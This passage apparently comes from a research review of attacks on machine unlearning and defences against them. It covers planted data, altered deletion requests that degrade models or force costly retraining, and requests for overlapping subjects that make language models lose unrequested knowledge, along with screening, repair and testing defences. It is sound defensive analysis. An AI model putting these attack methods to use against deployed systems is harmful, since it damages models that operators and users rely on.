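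In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) plant data to waste the operator's computing time. They attack a certified unlearning method that handles each deletion with a quick inverse-Hessian update and tracks an upper bound on the accumulated error. When this bound exceeds a set threshold, the operator has to retrain from scratch. Deleting the planted examples makes the bound grow unusually fast, so retraining comes much sooner. The bound is an explicit formula that contains the update, so an attacker can differentiate it without unrolling a series of unlearning steps. The retrained model may work perfectly well, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

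## Checking requests and limiting the damage

An operator can screen requests, choose for itself which data to unlearn, or control what the update does to the model. Huang and colleagues tested only screening. The evidence on controlling the update's effects comes from other researchers, who mostly studied different attacks.

### Comparing submitted images with the originals

The obvious check is to compare each submitted image with the training images and reject it if none is similar enough. An operator without room for all the training images can store a short fingerprint of each one instead.

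Huang and colleagues tried four image hashes, which are fingerprints that change only slightly when the image does. An average hash shrinks the image to a small greyscale grid, typically 8 by 8, and records whether each cell is brighter than the average. This gives 64 bits, and the distance between two images is the number of bits that differ. A difference hash records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. Perceptual and wavelet hashes separate an image's coarse patterns from its fine ones and summarise the coarse ones.

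They also tried LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal values. Its designers fitted the weights in this comparison to people's judgements of which images look alike. The sixth check was pixel distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. The operator needs the stored images themselves to compute it.

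Any such check has to accept honest requests, even when the user no longer has the exact file. Saving an image as a JPEG discards some detail even at the highest quality setting. Huang and colleagues therefore saved 100 CIFAR-10 training images as JPEGs at several quality settings, treated these copies as honest requests, and tested how well each check separated them from adversarial versions of the same images.

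They scored the checks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image is further from its original than a randomly chosen honest copy is. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. If two altered images have distances of 2 and 5, and two honest copies have distances of 1 and 3, the altered image is further away in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

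When the attack could change the pixels without limit, most checks scored above 0.7, and LPIPS did very well. When the attack had to stay within a fixed pixel distance of the originals, most scores fell, often to well below 0.5, and LPIPS became the weakest check. A score below 0.5 means that the altered images were usually closer to the originals than the JPEGs from honest requests were. Rejecting the closer images instead would not help the operator, because it would reject people who submit perfect copies.

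Even a score of 0.7 is weak. If both sets of distances followed normal distributions with the same spread, an operator who wanted to catch 90% of the altered images would have to reject about 70% of the honest copies. Averaging the distances over a whole request might make altered requests easier to detect, but only for checks that score above 0.5. One user's images may also share a JPEG setting, in which case much of the variation among honest copies would not average out.

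These checks are more useful against attackers who have no training data. Huang and colleagues expect them to catch most requests that start from unrelated photographs or random pixels, since those images are far from everything in the training set.

### Exact matching

Unlike an image hash, a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 changes completely when a single bit of the file changes. An operator who accepts only exact matches rejects every altered image, but also every honest copy that someone has re-encoded. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* mentions hash-checking as a safeguard against requests for data outside the training set, though Huang and colleagues did not test it.

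Exact matching takes little storage. At 32 bytes per image, the fingerprints for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images fill 1.6 megabytes. Exact matching also lets operators who have not kept the images run GA, which needs the forget set's pixels. An image that passes an exact match has the same pixels as the training image, so the operator can safely use the submitted file.

The number of honest users who would fail the check depends on where the data came from. People who uploaded files to a service may still have them, and the service could give them a receipt to identify each file later. Someone whose photograph a web crawler collected may never have had that version of the file. If their copy doesn't match, they should have another way to identify the data, since the photograph may well be in the training set.

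### Using the operator's own copy

Huang and colleagues propose that an operator who has kept the training data use a submitted image only to search for the stored original. The operator unlearns the closest match and discards the submission, so altered pixels never reach the update. A small dataset takes little storage, about 154 megabytes for CIFAR-10, but an operator who deletes the data after training cannot use this defence.

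The search needs a distance limit because every image, even random noise, has a closest match. Without that limit, the operator might unlearn a picture that belongs to someone else. The operator also has to check that the requester is entitled to have the stored image removed. Even with both safeguards, an attacker can choose a harmful combination of genuine images or ask for the deletion of planted ones.

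For language models, the operator may be able to build the forget set without the user submitting a collection of text. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (April 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues describe one such method, MAGE, in which the user supplies only a name or a short description of the person or thing to forget. They argue that this is easier to audit than submitted text, which may contain other people's data or hidden backdoors and exposes sensitive information a second time.

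MAGE first prompts the model about the target many times and counts how often each item appears in the answers. An item that appears in eight of ten answers scores 0.8, and MAGE drops items that score below a chosen threshold. It then prompts the model about each remaining item together with the target to find further associations. The model turns these associations into short statements and then into questions whose answer is the target. It also writes questions about related subjects that it should still know after unlearning.

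Li, Zhang and colleagues tested MAGE on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. With GA, the model's score on questions about the target fell from 0.68 to 0.54, and its score on related subjects fell from 0.69 to 0.64. With negative preference optimization (NPO), a different unlearning objective, the target score fell to 0.33, but the score on related subjects fell to 0.40 and the score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 0.41 to 0.17. So building the forget set internally keeps out manipulated text, but unlearning can still damage the model's other knowledge.

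The requester also still chooses what to ask the model to forget. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use this choice to make a model lose knowledge that nobody asked it to forget. The attacker looks for other subjects whose internal representations in the model overlap with those of the real target, and requests their removal. These subjects need not be obviously related to the target.

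Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over all settings, the score fell by 0.33 on the real target and by 0.08 on unrelated subjects. Random requests of the same size lowered the target score by only 0.05. The attack also worked, though less strongly, when the researchers chose the subjects using a smaller model from the same family. However, the attacker could choose from up to 100,000 subjects. A service that lets people remove only information about themselves would leave an attacker far fewer options.

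### When the forget set does not match the model's knowledge

A forget set can also do harm because the requester doesn't know what the model has learned. *Confess What You Know*, from September 2026, calls this forget-set misalignment and distinguishes two cases.

In the first, the request omits facts that the model has memorised. After 60 steps of GA on some of the facts about a group of fictitious people, the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.31 for the requested facts. For omitted facts about the same people, it fell to 0.62, almost the same as the 0.66 for facts about other people. The general damage to the model had affected the omitted facts, but the model had not specifically forgotten them.

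In the second case, the request includes facts the model never learned, which does more damage to its knowledge of other people, as described earlier.

*Confess What You Know* introduces CONFS to reduce both problems. This method also builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It prompts the model for information about a person, splits the reply into single facts and prompts it again with follow-up questions about them. It then samples several answers to each question and drops facts that the model doesn't reproduce consistently. The method uses GPT-4o to organise the facts and write the questions, so the personal information passes through a second model.

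The main test used GA to unlearn 10% of the benchmark's fictitious authors. The table shows the average probability of correct answers afterwards. Before unlearning, it was 0.99 for both groups.

| Forget set | Authors to forget | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own questions | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Facts the model recalled freely | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CONFS | 0.37 | 0.62 |

CONFS preserved much more knowledge about other authors, but forgetting was slightly weaker than with the benchmark's own questions. The model still lost over a third of its original probability on facts nobody had asked it to forget. By the paper's measure, 54% of the CONFS forget set still concerned facts outside the model's training, compared with 91% of the freely recalled set.

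These results make it harder to recognise an attack by its effects. An honest person who lists everything they want removed may well include facts that the model never learned, so a damaged model doesn't prove that the request was malicious.

### Limiting the size of the update

An operator can also cap the length of the forget gradient u at a limit C by scaling u down to length C whenever it is longer. One GA step then moves the parameters by at most ηC, whatever the images contain.

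The earlier second-order expansion suggests how much capping the gradient's length could help. In its example, a forget gradient of length 10 raised the retain loss by about 2.3. Capping the length at 1 reduces the increase to 0.023. But ten capped requests that push in the same direction would together move the parameters as far as the original one, and would again raise the loss by about 2.3. So the operator would have to limit the total movement across requests as well as each step. A cap can also weaken honest unlearning, because an unusual training example may legitimately have a long gradient.

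*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* provides some evidence on such limits, but for random deletions rather than attacks. It applied influence-function unlearning to a ResNet-50 that had 95.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 before unlearning. The table shows the accuracy after deleting 5% or 10% of the training data with different limits on the norm. The other listed settings were the same within each column.

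| Maximum norm | Accuracy after deleting 5% | Accuracy after deleting 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | not tested with these settings | 52.0% |
| 3 | 27.4% | not tested |
| 2 | 76.5% | not tested |
| 1 | 88.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% | 94.0% |

Tighter limits generally preserved more accuracy, although the drop from 88.3% to 76.6% was an exception. The researchers caution that lower accuracy may partly reflect more thorough removal of the deleted data. A limit can look good only because the update unlearns very little. With Fisher unlearning, no clipping limit the researchers tried prevented the model from collapsing.

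### Repairing the model after the update

The same paper mainly proposes repairing the model after unlearning, which it calls healing. The operator keeps some real images out of training as a reserve. When someone asks for an image to be deleted, the operator unlearns it, finds a similar image in the reserve, and trains the model briefly on the remaining data plus this replacement.

In the CIFAR-10 test, deleting 25 pictures of deer lowered accuracy to 66.8% with Fisher unlearning and 80.3% with influence functions, while a model retrained from scratch reached 91.0%. One epoch of healing raised accuracy to at best 90.1% for the Fisher model and 91.0% for the influence-function model, and three epochs raised it to at best 91.4% and 91.2%. For the influence-function model, three epochs on the remaining data alone, without the replacements, gave the best result.

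Repair was less successful after worse damage. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers deleted 25 examples chosen using the model's outputs, and influence-function unlearning reduced accuracy to 11.7%. Five epochs of healing raised it to 87.7% with similar replacements and 92.7% with random ones, both well short of the 98.7% from retraining. All of these experiments deleted genuine images, so they don't show whether the method could repair a model after an attack with altered ones.

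Healing also uses up much of the computing time that approximate unlearning saves. The CIFAR-10 model had trained for only five epochs, so three epochs of healing take about 60% as long as retraining. Reserving data for healing also leaves less for training, which can reduce accuracy. The original model's accuracy was 91.5% in the healing experiment, which held back 30% of the training images, compared with 95.3% in the earlier experiment on the full dataset, although other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gap.

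A replacement that closely resembles the deleted image also conflicts with the purpose of deletion, because it may teach the model much of the same information again. The paper acknowledges this and describes healing as suited to cases where the operator wants to meet a formal requirement without actually removing knowledge. Someone who wants the model to forget their face would have good reason to object to training on a near-identical picture.

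Qian and colleagues take a different approach against their own attack, in which the attacker submits altered images as corrections to the training data. The operator carries out the request, then looks for suspicious images in the updated training set. As in gradient alignment, the altered images' gradients have to resemble the gradient of the target image with the wrong label, so these gradients tend to differ from those of other images in the same class.

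The defence computes every image's gradient and selects representative images in each class, called medoids, so that every other image's gradient is close to a medoid's. An image with an unusual gradient tends to become an isolated medoid. The operator then unlearns the isolated medoids.

| Unlearning method | Images altered | Attack success before and after defence | Test accuracy before and after defence |
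|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded retraining | 4% | 52.5% → 0% | 62.9% → 74.2% |
| Sharded retraining | 10% | 97.5% → 2.5% | 61.2% → 71.1% |
| First-order update | 4% | 65.0% → 0% | 88.6% → 82.7% |
| First-order update | 10% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 80.5% |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 62.5% → 0% | 88.7% → 83.3% |
| Unrolling SGD | 10% | 100% → 0% | 74.9% → 82.6% |

The defence stopped nearly all the attacks. Qian and colleagues say it also maintains test accuracy, but the two approximate methods lost about six points when the attacker had altered 4% or 6% of the images. An operator who ran the defence routinely would sometimes lose this accuracy even when the attack itself had little effect on general accuracy.

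The tests favoured the defence in other ways. The researchers used the same attacks as before, which were not designed to avoid detection. For sharded retraining, they applied the defence only to the fragments they had attacked, whereas a real operator would have to check every fragment. The results for the two approximate methods come from Dogfish, a small dataset with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish.

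It would also need changes to work against adversarial deletion requests, because altered images submitted for deletion never enter the training set and the operator wouldn't find them there. The operator could compare their gradients with those of genuine images before the update, but the published experiments don't test this.

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose SAUP, a repair method for language models, to counter their attack through overlapping subjects. The operator keeps a list of subjects to protect and checks which of them overlap with an incoming request. After the normal unlearning run, further training restores the affected subjects. To keep the requested subjects forgotten, this training also raises the loss on them and removes the part of each repair step that would bring them back.

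In one test with GA on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the attack lowered the score on the protected subjects from 0.84 to 0.50, and SAUP restored it to 0.80. But SAUP also raised the score on the requested subjects to 0.59, after unlearning had lowered it from 0.83 to 0.38. By this measure, nearly half of the removed knowledge returned. A person who had requested the deletion in good faith would lose much of its benefit if their data overlapped with a protected subject.

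### Testing before release

Testing the model before deployment would largely protect against attacks that cause general damage. A test on 10,000 holdout images has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, so it would reveal even a small fraction of the 90-point drop in accuracy that the most dramatic attacks cause. The operator could then restore the old parameters. The attack in its simplest form would succeed only against a service that deploys updates automatically without testing them.

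Damage to one class is harder to see when there are many classes. If accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes falls by 80 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 points, which is 40 more errors on a 50,000-image test set. Reporting accuracy for each class would reveal this, but not an attack on a single image that isn't in the test set. An operator can't test a language model on every possible subject. Li, Zhu and colleagues point out that standard verification checks only whether the requested subjects are gone, while the damaged model may answer other questions fluently but wrongly.

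The operator also has to decide how large a drop in test accuracy to tolerate. Huang and colleagues report that test accuracy after honest requests to unlearn ten CIFAR-10 images has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. With a limit of two points, the operator would probably reject many honest requests of this size, while a limit of ten would let an attacker do noticeable damage. For honest requests to unlearn 100 images, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so the operator could set a stricter limit for requests of that size.

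The operator can easily return to the old parameters if the test fails immediately. If the operator discovers the damage only after several more requests, they have to restore an earlier copy and repeat all the later deletions. Keeping old copies is also a problem, because they still reflect the data that people have asked the operator to erase.

After a failed test, the operator also has to decide what to do about the request. If the submitted images were never in the training set, there is nothing to erase and the operator can refuse. But if they are genuine training data that the requester has a right to have deleted, discarding the update leaves a lawful request unfulfilled. The same is true if an attacker submits an altered copy of a training image, since the original is still in the training set. The operator can then try again with the stored copy and a smaller learning rate, but if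 that fails too, retraining may be the only option.

An attacker can then do harm in a different way, by sending requests that reliably fail the test. These force the operator to spend the computing time that approximate unlearning was supposed to save, much like Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld's attack on certified unlearning. An operator can reduce the computing time by collecting the failed requests and retraining once for all of them, but then everyone who made one waits longer for their data to be erased.
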